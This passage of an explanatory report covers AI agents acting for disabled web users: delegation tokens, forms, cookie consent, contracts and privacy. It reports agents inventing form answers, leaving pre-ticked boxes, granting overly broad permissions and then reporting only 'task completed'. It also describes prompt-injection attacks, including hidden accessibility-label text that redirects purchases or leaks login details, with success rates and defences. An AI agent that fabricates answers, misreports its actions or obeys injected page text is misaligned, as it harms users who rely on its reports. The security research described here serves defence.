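A delegation token works only if the website can check it, understand the actions it lists and refuse all others. Supporting this takes more work than labelling buttons, which many website owners still haven't done. The websites where disabled people most need an agent will therefore probably be among the last to accept tokens, although nobody seems to have measured this.

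Shops may accommodate agents sooner if agents bring them customers. Flanagan expects businesses to invest in making their websites easier for agents to use, but thinks it is too early to know whether disabled people will benefit. A city has less reason to hurry, since residents can't renew their permits anywhere else.

Some of the proposals need little from the website's owner. Meunier and Major's draft lets a company that handles a website's incoming traffic check signatures for it, and a payment processor could handle mandates in a similar way. But the parking portal's owner, or the supplier of its software, would have to require separate permissions for renewing a permit and changing an address. No outside company can easily add that separation.

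Until then, the resident can log in herself and use her browser to limit the agent. The browser could keep the agent on the portal's web address, block the account-settings page, log out after the renewal and offer only a payment card with a $25 limit. This works without the city's cooperation, but it is less precise than a token because the portal may use the same "Save" button for a renewal and a change of address.

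Even if the portal ignored a signed permission, the resident could use it to show the agent's maker, or a court, what she had allowed. But it wouldn't necessarily get her money back from a US bank, because Regulation E has an exception for customers who give someone else access.

### Does the user have to reveal a disability?

The city already knows that the resident is disabled because it issued the permit, but the grocer doesn't know this about its customer. Under most of the proposals the grocer has no reason to ask, because a token needs to show only that the customer authorised the agent, not the customer's reason for using one.

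A disabled customer and their agent could tell the website about the agent, about the disability, or about neither.

| What they declare | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The website can apply its rules for agents without learning about the disability | It may block the agent |
| The disability | The website may make an exception or offer help | Stigma, unequal treatment and demands for proof |
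| Neither | The user keeps both facts private and avoids blanket bans on agents | The website may suspect fraud, and its records will show the agent's acts as the user's |

Declaring only the agent reveals the least about the user for what it achieves, because many people use agents for convenience. But a signature from a specialist product such as Screen Agent, the voice-first prototype, would suggest to every website that its user was probably disabled. Small accessibility projects could avoid this by sending their requests through a shared service with a neutral name, though the service's operator would then see which websites each user visited.

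Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to one person, because websites could use it to track that person. This is hard to avoid when an agent runs in the user's own browser. Websites could recognise each user if every computer had a different key, but a single key copied to all the computers would be easy to steal. The agent's maker could keep the key on its own server and sign requests there, though it would then learn which websites its users visit.

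Identity providers can see similar details of people's lives. South and colleagues warn that a company such as Google could connect an agent's activity across services. If the resident's token named the disabled-parking page, her provider could learn about her disability even though the grocer never did. To avoid this, the token could name the city's general portal instead. South and colleagues also describe verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a user can show without contacting the provider each time. These can be limited to the facts a website needs.

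A credential could show that its holder may use an assistant without disclosing a diagnosis. But showing it would still reveal a disability if only disabled people could get one. A credential available to anyone would avoid this, and would amount to ordinary permission to use an agent. That design is better for a grocer, which needs to know that the agent will behave but doesn't need to know the customer's condition.

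A customer who wants a specific adjustment may still choose to explain why. In a survey WebAIM published in 2014, more than three-quarters of screen-reader users were comfortable with websites detecting their screen reader if it led to a more accessible experience. But the question assumed a benefit, and people might answer differently if a website could use the information to turn them away.

### Should agents have to declare themselves?

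Website owners have good reasons to want a rule that every agent must identify itself. They could then limit an agent that loads too many pages, contact its maker when it malfunctions, and investigate fraud without mistaking software for a customer. Similarly, NIST objects to shared passwords because they make it hard to establish who carried out a transaction.

A record that separates an agent's actions from the customer's own would also help disabled users, because it makes it easier to show what happened if, for example, the agent sends $400 to a stranger. South and colleagues add that some online spaces meant for people could admit agents linked to a verified person, including those acting for people who can't take part directly. If websites can't recognise such agents, they may exclude all automated visitors.

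The main argument against compulsory disclosure is that websites could use it to block people. A customer who can't operate the checkout would have to disclose that they are using an agent, the only tool that works for them, and the shop could then refuse the order. Perplexity's Comet allegedly identifies itself as an ordinary browser, which avoids this problem but has led to a legal dispute.

Disabled people have also never had to tell websites about their other tools. Browsers don't normally send websites any sign that a visitor uses a screen reader. It would be hard to write a rule that covered agents but not assistive technology. When a voice-control user says "click Place order", software presses the button. If the same user says "order the usual groceries" and the software makes forty clicks, most people would call it an agent, but there is no obvious number of clicks at which voice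 control becomes one.

A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would also bind honest users more than dishonest ones. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for agents that identify themselves voluntarily, and they warn in their draft that a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is human. A ticket reseller would leave the signature out, so the shop would recognise the blind customer's agent but not the reseller's.

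The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. That could cover an agent chatting with a shop assistant, but it is unlikely to cover ordinary browsing, where the agent deals with a web server rather than a person.

A duty to disclose the agent would be fairest when the agent does something consequential, such as paying or submitting an application, because records matter most there. An agent that only reads a page does little that a screen reader doesn't already do. Websites should have a duty too. If a site turns away a declared agent, it should offer the customer another way to finish the task without help. Otherwise, disabled customers would have good reason not to disclose the agent.

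## Forms, consent screens and agreements

An authorization token can let an agent submit an application, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are accurate. When an agent completes a form, dismisses a cookie banner or accepts a shop's terms, its click counts as the user's own statement, even if the user was never told what the text said.

### How an agent fills in a form

An agent starts by working out what each field is for, then looks for a matching fact in the user's request, a stored profile or a document. *FormFactory* (2025), a benchmark with 25 forms and 13,800 field values, reports that this matching is harder than following a plain command because field names and layouts vary between forms. For example, a box labelled "surname" on one form may be labelled "family name" on another. The models tested in *FormGym* (2025) often had the answer but couldn't put it in the right place.

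Agents have become better at finding controls since then, but they still encounter fields they don't have the information to fill in. An agent can leave such a field blank, ask the user, search the user's other files or make up an answer. Leaving a required field blank usually produces a validation error, such as "Enter an amount". Most validation checks test only the format of an answer, so an agent that keeps trying values until the page accepts one may end up with a false answer.

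In an example from *Fara-1.5*, a user had given an agent ratings for a feedback form and permission to submit it, but no answer to a required question about how a colleague could improve. The agent asked the user for the comment, entered it word for word and submitted the form. By contrast, Comet invented data for a government form in the session that Colazzo and Anzillotti describe.

An agent that searches the user's files for an answer may disclose something true that the user didn't want to share. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent frameworks with six models on job applications, shop returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Each form had a field whose answer wasn't in the material the user had provided but was available elsewhere, such as in the user's account. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The rate would probably be lower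 on ordinary forms, because these forms encouraged applicants to add details and the researchers counted every optional field the agent filled in as a disclosure.

When the researchers told agents to use only authorised sources, task success fell to 30%, and 77% of the completed tasks still involved a disclosure. A separate check of each field just before submission removed more than 96% of the disclosures without reducing task success any further.

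### A guess on a benefits application

Suppose a blind woman applies for a disability benefit that pays less to people with more income. She gives her agent her address, her bank details and a doctor's letter. The form has a required field for gifts and other income in the past month. Her sister gives her $150 a month towards the rent, but she hasn't told the agent, so it leaves the field blank. The page rejects the blank, and the agent enters 0, which is false.

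The last page has a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that everything in the application is true. When the agent ticks the box, types her name and submits the form, the wrong zero becomes her formal statement to the government.

She probably hasn't committed perjury, because that requires stating something she doesn't believe. But the agency can still ask for its money back. If the benefit falls by a dollar for each dollar of income, she owes $1,800 after a year. She may also have to convince an investigator that software chose the answer, when only her name appears in the agency's records.

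A guess can also cost an applicant money. The doctor's letter covers only her eyesight, so the agent might answer "no difficulty" to questions about walking and washing. If she also has severe arthritis, the agency may pay her less than she is entitled to.

| Field | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Name, address, date of birth | Copy it from the user's stored details |
| County, worked out from the address | Fill it in and mark it as inferred |
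| Income, savings, members of the household | Ask, unless the user supplied the answer for this application |
| Health and daily abilities | Use the user's own answer |
| "None" or "no" where the user has said nothing | Ask |
| Declaration under penalty of perjury | Read it out with the answers it covers and wait for an explicit yes |
| Signature | Leave it to the user, or type the name only when the user directs it for this document |

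An electronic signature in US law can be a typed name, a click or even a sound, but the person must intend to sign. Courts already accept signatures by human helpers, so it may not matter whose software types the name. It matters much more that the user knew what she was signing. If she tells an agent to "apply for the benefit" and it enters a zero on the form without reading it to her, her instruction is weak evidence that she meant to vouch for that figure.

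### Cookie banners and permission dialogs

A cookie banner is a request for permission to store cookies or track the visitor in similar ways. Some cookies are necessary, such as the one that stores the contents of a shopping basket, and others let advertisers follow the visitor from site to site. A permission dialog is a request for access to something of the user's, such as their location or photographs. The user may be able to allow narrow access ("this photo"), allow broad access ("all photos") or refuse.

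A user who asks for groceries has usually said nothing about cookies, so the agent has little to guide it except its goal of getting to the groceries. People also want to get past the cookie banner, and many banners exploit this impatience. They may highlight "Accept all", hide the refusal behind "Settings" or tick a box in advance. Designers and researchers call these manipulative designs dark patterns. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Advance Metrics in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything, and only 0.4% opened the detailed settings.

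#### Agents on manipulative pages

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on four imitation websites with manipulative designs that could be switched on and off. One design was a cookie pop-up with a blue "Accept All Cookies" button and a refusal option several clicks away. Another added an unrequested warranty to the basket. When a page had one such design, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Skyvern did so 72% of the time and Agent-E only 12%. Agent-E's low rate is weak evidence that it resists manipulation, because it completed only about 30% of its tasks, and the weaker agents often got stuck before they reached the manipulative design.

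People resist deceptive designs better than agents do. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from saved copies of real websites. On the real pages, the designs steered agents in 55% to 71% of attempts and people in 33%. Agents completed nearly every generated task once the designs were removed, so the designs caused the failures, not the tasks themselves.

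Cuvin and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer when they used larger models or more reasoning. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that extra reasoning can strengthen the effect of some nudges. A newer model can still be less susceptible than an older one. In *DECEPTICON*, 71% of the generated designs worked on GPT-5, compared with 79% on the older GPT-4o. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well but still went on to the checkout when prices were abnormal.

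The most relevant test for permission dialogs, *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), gave three models tasks that required one permission, such as access to a file. In the most manipulative version, the dialog highlighted and preselected an option broader than the task required.

| Model | Tasks completed | Correct permission chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 98% | 26% |
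| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 40% |

With a neutral dialog, the two Qwen models chose the right permission 82% and 72% of the time. A user who heard only "task completed" would have no reason to suspect that the agent had granted access to everything in a folder. When the dialog preselected the narrow option, Qwen2.5 granted the right permission 96% of the time but finished only 64% of its tasks.

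#### Supervision and automatic checks

Agents may notice a manipulative design and still go along with it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 such designs. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's information, but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped and asked the user instead.

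Tang and colleagues then had 22 people do half the tasks alone and supervise recordings of Operator for the other half. With supervision, the share who avoided the harmful default rose from 33% to 80%, and the share who avoided a confusingly worded consent question from 45% to 82%. Each percentage is based on only about eleven people. Supervisors did worse when a website falsely implied that they had to register, and several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. A blind supervisor would depend on the agent to mention the ticked box.

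Automatic checks could help without demanding as much attention from the user. Wang and colleagues gave a second model the text of the options but not the screenshot, so it couldn't see which option the page highlighted. If the two models' answers differed, both reconsidered, and the second model's answer was final. With this check, the agents chose the right permission 96% to 100% of the time and still completed at least 98% of the tasks.

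*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes software that looks for anything on the page that would make a legitimate click do something the user hasn't authorised, such as a warranty in the basket or a ticked box. It removes the warranty or unticks the box, confirms that the change worked, and only then lets the agent check out. On Ersoy and colleagues' websites, it cut the success rate of single manipulative designs from 29.5% to 4.5%. On a separate set of shopping tasks, it cut the rate from 37.5% to 0.3%, but the agent completed fewer tasks, partly because some of the deceptive pages had no safe way to finish.

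### What a screen-reader user hears

A screen reader doesn't normally announce that "Accept all" is bright blue, so visual emphasis affects blind visitors less. The order of the page and the names of its buttons matter more. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, ran the NVDA screen reader automatically on 2,061 websites and found cookie notices on 1,058 of them.

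NVDA could read 95% of the notices, but only 39% appeared within the first 30 words of the page. When it could read the notice, it read a median of 165 words before the first mention of cookies. Only 37% of notices had a title identifying them, and 42% had buttons whose names explained the choice. The last test was strict, since it failed buttons labelled just "Accept", which are clear enough to someone who has just heard the notice but not to someone moving from button to button.

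Clarke and Mehrnezhad judged that half the notices broke UK privacy rules, because they had no direct way to refuse or made refusing less prominent than accepting. Of these notices, 31% had descriptive buttons, compared with 54% of the others. The average number of tracking requests per site rose from 43 to 218 after acceptance, but was about 44 after refusal. On about one site in five, accepting also left the page without the marker that screen-reader users rely on to jump to the main content.

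The study used a script instead of blind participants, so it shows what people would hear but not what they would choose. It makes a good case for letting an agent handle the banner, as long as the agent follows the user's wishes rather than just pressing the easiest button.

### Can an agent consent for its user?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. Consent to use health data must also be explicit. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Leaving such a box ticked is still not valid consent when an agent does it.

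Refusing non-essential cookies is legally simple because a website needs consent to use them. An agent can follow a general instruction to refuse them, and the refusal doesn't have to be well informed.

Acceptance is harder to delegate than refusal. Suppose a user hears what a newspaper wants to collect and says, "Let them count their readers, but don't share anything with advertisers." An agent that selects those options carries out a specific, informed choice, and there is little reason to treat its click differently from that of a relative helping the user. The GDPR's preamble also lists choosing technical settings as a way to consent. But an instruction to "accept whatever gets me to the page" covers companies and purposes the user has never heard of, so the resulting consent is unlikely to be specific or informed. If the agent accepts only because the banner is in its way, the click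 doesn't express the user's wishes. The GDPR doesn't mention AI agents, so courts may disagree with some of this.

The Advance Metrics figures support the view that most people who click "Accept all" are no better informed than users whose agents click it for them. This is a reason to doubt much of the consent that websites already collect, and it doesn't justify accepting more of it from agents. The website has to be able to prove consent, and it often can't tell who clicked. Even if the consent turns out to be invalid, the advertisers already have the data.

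Users could avoid cookie banners altogether by stating their preference once in the browser, which would signal it to each website automatically. The European Commission proposed requiring websites to respect such signals and large browser makers to provide them, but the Council removed the idea from its draft on 18 June, according to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026). Dachwitz describes the lobbying that preceded this in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026).

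The Council's position of 21 October also omits the signal, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. Under that position, websites would have to let people refuse with one click and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. For a switch user who takes 15 seconds per click, refusing would take 15 seconds instead of the 45 needed for three clicks. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October. Once the institutions agree, the Council's text would give member states 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law, so agents will have to deal with banners for years.

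### When an agent's click makes a contract

American law on automated contracts is older than today's AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, a definition that easily covers a shopping agent.

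Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms resulted. Under E-SIGN, a court can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. A shop can therefore usually treat an agent's order as the customer's own, and the software isn't a party to the contract.

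UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It has no force until a country enacts it.

| Text | When a customer may escape a mistake |
|---|---|
| UETA | An individual makes an error with the other side's automated system, has no chance to prevent or correct it, reports it promptly, returns what they received and gets no benefit from it |
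| E-SIGN | It has no rule on errors, so other contract law applies |
| UNCITRAL model law | The customer could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew this or should have known it |

UETA's rule on errors protects an individual who types 20 cartons of milk instead of two and gets no chance to correct it. If the customer's agent makes that error, a shop could argue that the individual made no error and the rule doesn't apply. Most checkouts also have a review page, which probably counts as a chance to correct the order even if the agent never read it out. The customer would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is more likely to help if the shop had reason to notice. An order for 200 cartons from someone who always buys two should look odd to any shop. (Who bears the loss from a wrong payment is a separate matter, governed by payment law.)

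Before a company replaces a legally required paper notice with an electronic one, E-SIGN also requires the consumer to consent in a way that reasonably shows they can open the electronic version. An agent's click shows only that the agent can open the document, which a blind consumer may still be unable to read with a screen reader.

### An arbitration clause that nobody read aloud

Suppose a blind customer asks an agent to join a shop's loyalty programme. The sign-up page has a box marked "I agree to the terms", with a link to the terms. They require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The agent ticks the box and reports, "You've joined." A year later, the customer sues the shop because she can't use its payment terminals, and the shop asks the court to send her to arbitration.

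Blind customers sued the Container Store, an American chain, over payment terminals without tactile keypads, and the company tried to enforce an arbitration clause from its loyalty programme. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the agreement unenforceable, according to Justia's *National Federation of the Blind v. Container Store, Inc* (2018). Some of the customers had joined at the till with a cashier's help and had "zero hint" of any terms, according to the ruling as quoted by Public Justice. The court also found the agreement illusory because the company had kept the right to change it at will.

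The shop in the example has a better case because its page did mention terms. US courts generally hold people to terms they had reasonable notice of, even if they did not read them, and usually even if they could not. The First Circuit (2021) enforced an arbitration clause against a cleaner who could have seen it by scrolling. The shop would argue that its page gave notice to the agent and that the agent's click counts as the customer's.

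The customer could reply that although UETA attributes the click to her, ordinary contract law decides which terms she agreed to. She asked to join a loyalty programme, not to give up her right to sue, and nobody told her there were any terms. If the link to the terms had no label, she could add that she wouldn't have found them by herself either. The shop would probably win if the page was properly labelled, but on an inaccessible page her position would be much closer to that of the Container Store's customers.

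#### Sighted people don't read the terms either

The shop could say that releasing her from the clause would be unfair, because it binds every sighted customer who ticked the box without reading. Releasing her would also invite abuse, since people could keep the contracts they liked and blame their agents for the rest.

Sighted customers who skip the terms still see the box, know that they are agreeing to something, and can stop to read if a lot is at stake. A blind customer whose agent ticks the box without telling her doesn't get that choice. But an agent can also search twenty pages of terms in seconds and answer questions about them, which gives her a better chance of understanding them than most sighted customers have. If it tells her that there are terms and offers to explain them, and she says "just sign me up", she is in the same position as anyone else who skips them. The fairest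 test is therefore whether she learned that there were terms to read. On that view, much of the responsibility falls on the agent's maker, who decides whether the agent mentions them.

### Safeguards before and after the click

The agent could record whether each answer in a form came from the user's own words, a particular document, or an inference. Ordinary software could then stop the agent from submitting a benefits application with an inferred income. It could also read out only the answers that need attention, for example "You haven't told me about other income. I put zero." If each answer takes five seconds to hear, reading out six answers instead of all 60 in a form would cut the time from five minutes to half a minute.

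That shortcut isn't enough for a declaration, because documents can be out of date and users can make mistakes. Before the applicant signs, the agent should save a draft so that she can listen at her own pace without the page timing out. It should then read out the exact wording of the declaration and every answer about income, household and health.

Users could store their cookie preferences once for the agent to apply to each banner. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that makes routine choices from a profile, passes unclear or risky ones to the user and records its reasons for later review. Refusal is the sensible default, since users can accept later but can't recall data a company has already received. The agent shouldn't predict consent from past behaviour. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) warns that such predictions can be wrong and take control away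 from users. As the dual-process study suggests, website designers could mark preselected options in the page's code so that software can recognise them.

Finally, the agent should keep a record of the full text it accepted, as it stood that day, the options the page had preselected, and whether the user heard and approved them. The record should be ordinary text that a screen reader can handle, and the user should control it because it may contain medical and financial details. A benefits investigator could use it to confirm that the agent had supplied the zero. It could also help the shop if it shows that the agent offered to read the arbitration clause and the customer declined.

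## Malicious page content and private data

Pre-ticked boxes and misleading buttons are meant to deceive people, but they also deceive agents. In prompt injection, someone targets the agent itself by placing text in a page or message that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user.

Suppose a blind customer asks an agent to buy the cheapest kettle on a shopping site. The cheapest costs $25, but the page for a $60 kettle contains hidden instructions for AI agents to choose that one. An agent that follows them puts the $60 kettle in the basket and may report that it found the best match.

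Malicious instructions on a page can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents together as text. Developers train models to follow only the user, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from other text. The site's owner may not be at fault, since Anthropic lists advertisements and embedded documents among the places where malicious instructions can appear.

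An agent that follows the wrong instructions can expose private data as well as make an unwanted purchase. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. Researchers at the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers in early 2026. Four had a weakness that let an injection on one page make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). If the customer is logged in to her email, an injection on a shopping page could expose her messages.

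### Hidden text in accessibility labels

A shop's website might label a picture of a basket "Place order" for screen readers, in text that sighted visitors never see. Many agents also read this label because they use the page's accessibility tree, which is far shorter than its code, as *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains. A message to agents in such a label would therefore be invisible to sighted customers and to staff who checked the page by looking at it.

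*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) showed that text reaching an agent through the accessibility tree could make it give away login details. The agent used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of attack on Android phones. The researchers built an app that displayed ordinary text but had an extra instruction in its accessibility tree to look up the phone's build number, a harmless stand-in for something worse.

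The agents obeyed the malicious instructions in between 2 of 5 and 19 of 20 attempts, depending on the software and model. Screenshots did not reliably protect them, since one combination of software and model obeyed in all ten attempts in which it also had a screenshot. The samples were small and both models were publicly downloadable, so the rates may not apply to commercial agents.

On real websites, attackers seem to prefer ordinary text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pages with injections for *BrowseSafe++*, most of them from live websites. About three-quarters of the injections were in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts or shared documents, and only 136 were in image descriptions or accessibility labels. The figure of 136 is probably an undercount, because the researchers required each injection to show up in a screenshot, and moved or discarded those that didn't.

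Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026), an article about W3C staff's proposal for guidance against hiding messages in labels, points out that a blind person using a screen reader would hear such a message. She could catch a message that a sighted customer would miss, but if she delegates the shopping to an agent, she no longer listens to the page.

Agents can't ignore labels that sighted people don't see, because those labels identify the buttons. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest comparing the accessibility tree with the screenshot and flagging text that appears only in the tree. On a well-labelled site, this check would flag every properly described icon, so the software would also have to judge the text of each label.

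### How often agents are misled

Developers report rapid progress against such attacks. A single attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a screen without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

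Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, independently tested handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban argues that older papers report rates of 42% to 98% because they emphasise retired or unusually weak models and use attack text optimised by software. However, handwritten attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time when the same models worked as coding agents, so the resistance seen in a browser may not carry over to agents that operate other desktop software.

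Chen and colleagues measured how much optimising an injection affects its success. They first tried each injection as they had found it. If it failed, a program examined the agent's response, rewrote the text and tried again, up to 64 times. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, such as making it recommend the more expensive kettle. Others aimed to make it take an action, such as sending a message.

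| Model | Original text | After rewriting | Rewritten attacks on the answer | Rewritten attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Malicious page content was much less likely to make the two stronger models take harmful actions than give false answers. That is less reassuring for a blind shopper, who may rely on the agent's answer to decide what to buy.

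Added defences help most against attackers who don't keep trying. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that checks each page and blocks suspicious ones before the agent reads them. They tested it with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. VentureBeat gives comparable before-and-after figures for Anthropic's safeguards.

| Agent | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed without the defence | With the defence |
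|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Models can also recognise an injection and follow it anyway. Chen and colleagues had newer models classify pages and, separately, carry out a task on the same pages. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The researchers counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone specified in the injection, and told the agents not to pause for confirmation, which may explain the difference from Anthropic's figure of zero for Opus 5.

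Many agents are on sale to anyone, so an attacker who usually couldn't watch a stranger's agent fail and try again 63 times could test injections on their own copy and publish only the version that works. The high rates therefore apply when a determined attacker knows which agent the victim uses, and the low rates apply to careless attacks. The risk per page visited also depends on how many pages contain injections. Chen and colleagues' collection can't be used to estimate that, because they searched mainly among pages that already looked suspicious. OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge for agents.

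### Do disabled users run a greater risk?

The researchers ran these tests without human users, so the results don't show whether disabled people are deceived more often. The argument that they face a greater risk combines findings from other studies with some inference.

| Reason for concern | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't see that something is wrong | In Peng and colleagues' field study, blind and low-vision users were nearly always unaware of choices the agent had made for them | They would miss the signs of an attack in the same way |
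| The user depends on the agent's report | In 182 of 194 successful attacks that changed something, Chen and colleagues' protected agent also finished the user's task | The report would sound normal, and the user would have no reason to check |
| The user has no other way to finish | Participants in the American Foundation for the Blind's diaries never finished the task in 20% of cases where they met a barrier | They would keep using an agent they had doubts about |

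The first reason is strongest when the evidence is on the screen. A sighted customer may notice a $60 kettle in the basket, or a page that has nothing to do with kettles, while a blind customer may get no such signal. Someone with limited hand movement may see the problem but not reach the stop button in time, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Blind users are likely to face a greater risk than sighted users from visible changes, such as an order for the wrong kettle, but this is much less certain for theft that nobody can see. Sight helps less if the agent copies an email in the background and then completes the order correctly. Sighted people also miss a lot, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Some blind users already keep banking and personal documents away from agents, which limits what an attacker could get. An approval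 prompt that takes the product and price directly from the basket would let both blind and sighted customers notice the wrong kettle.

Defences can also cause more problems for disabled users than for others. Chen and colleagues' detector wrongly blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%. A false alarm may prevent someone from finishing a task if they delegated it because the page doesn't work with a screen reader, while a customer who can use a mouse can open the blocked page and finish by hand.

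### What leaves the computer

Even when nobody attacks the agent, its maker usually receives a great deal of private information. If the agent sends a new view of the page at every step, a forty-click grocery order would transmit about forty views of the customer's account, which might include her name, address and past orders. An application for disability benefit would add her income, bank details and doctor's letter. US health-privacy law binds doctors and insurers, but generally not an AI company that a patient chooses to use.

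The material can also reveal a disability that isn't stated on any form. Users may say that they can't see a photograph, or ask for every button to be described. A screenshot of the whole desktop may show magnified text, inverted colours or the moving highlight of switch software. A company that stored months of these details could probably make a good guess at a user's disability, though no single detail would prove it.

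*BrowseSafe++* shows what pages an agent's maker can keep. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, started from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept about 603,000 pages that an automatic detector flagged, and sampled up to 3,000 others a day that contained suspicious phrases. Some of the pages came from email and shared documents.

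The researchers masked personal information before analysing the pages, and replaced names, brands and contact details before including a page in the benchmark. They had good reason to keep the pages, because detectors trained on real attacks protect users better. But the detector flagged far more pages than contained an injection, so a false alarm can lead a company to store a harmless private page.

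### Keeping more of it private

The most direct protection is to run the model on the user's own computer, as the student prototype Screen Agent does. Users then don't have to send screenshots and benefit forms to an AI company or trust its retention policy. However, according to a W3C session description, agents that interpret both a page's code and its pixels need a lot of computing power, which limits models running on users' devices. In *A11y-CUA*, the downloadable Qwen3-VL did far worse than Claude.

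A local model doesn't prevent prompt injection either. The phone agents that obeyed hidden labels used downloadable models. An agent that never sends pages to its maker can still be tricked into sending them to an attacker, so a user who chooses one for privacy might increase the risk of exposing data to attackers.

When the model runs on a company's servers, the retention rules matter most. A user needs to know how long the company keeps screenshots and chat messages, whether staff can view them, whether the company trains models on them, and whether deleting a conversation also deletes the screenshots. The answers can depend on the model. A blog post, legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic was introducing 30-day retention of business customers' traffic for its most capable class of models, for safety reasons. A small company that built an accessibility agent on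 one of those models could not then promise users that no one would keep copies of their pages.

A separate browser profile limits what the agent can reach, because each profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords. If the customer creates one for shopping and logs in only to the grocer, an injection in that profile can't use her email session, because she isn't logged in to email there. This would reduce the harm from the weakness that the University of Washington researchers found. It doesn't protect the grocery account itself or change what the agent's maker receives from the grocer's pages.

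Profiles also take work to set up. A switch user has to log in again in each one, and a blind user who relies on hCaptcha's accessibility cookie has to get it again. Agent makers could reduce this work by offering a ready-made, empty profile and letting the user choose which accounts to add.

### An AI company or a human reader

Someone who can't read a benefits letter has to share it with another person or an outside service, unless a model running on their own device can read it well enough. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, most respondents preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive information, but only if the tool neither saved nor shared the images.

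The argument for using an AI agent instead of a relative or partner is that the company running the agent doesn't know the user personally. A sister who reads out a diagnosis may worry, give advice or tell the rest of the family. A user may have good reason to keep a bank statement from a partner who controls the household's money. An agent also spares the user from being overheard.

One argument for a human reader is that a relative sees one letter and soon forgets most of the figures, while the company running an AI agent may hold an exact, searchable copy of hundreds of pages, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. A human reader also sees the page as it appears on the screen, so text in an invisible label can't mislead them, and they may recognise a visible scam. A confidentiality agreement can bind paid interpreters, although their employer may record calls.

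The better choice depends on whether the user has more reason to fear the company or the person helping. Someone hiding savings from an abusive partner is probably safer with a company, while someone with a trusted friend may reasonably prefer not to create a permanent record. The user can also limit what each of them sees. A local model could find the two or three figures that matter in the letter, and the user could then ask a person to check only those, with the rest of the page covered.

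## Computer-access law and websites' terms of use

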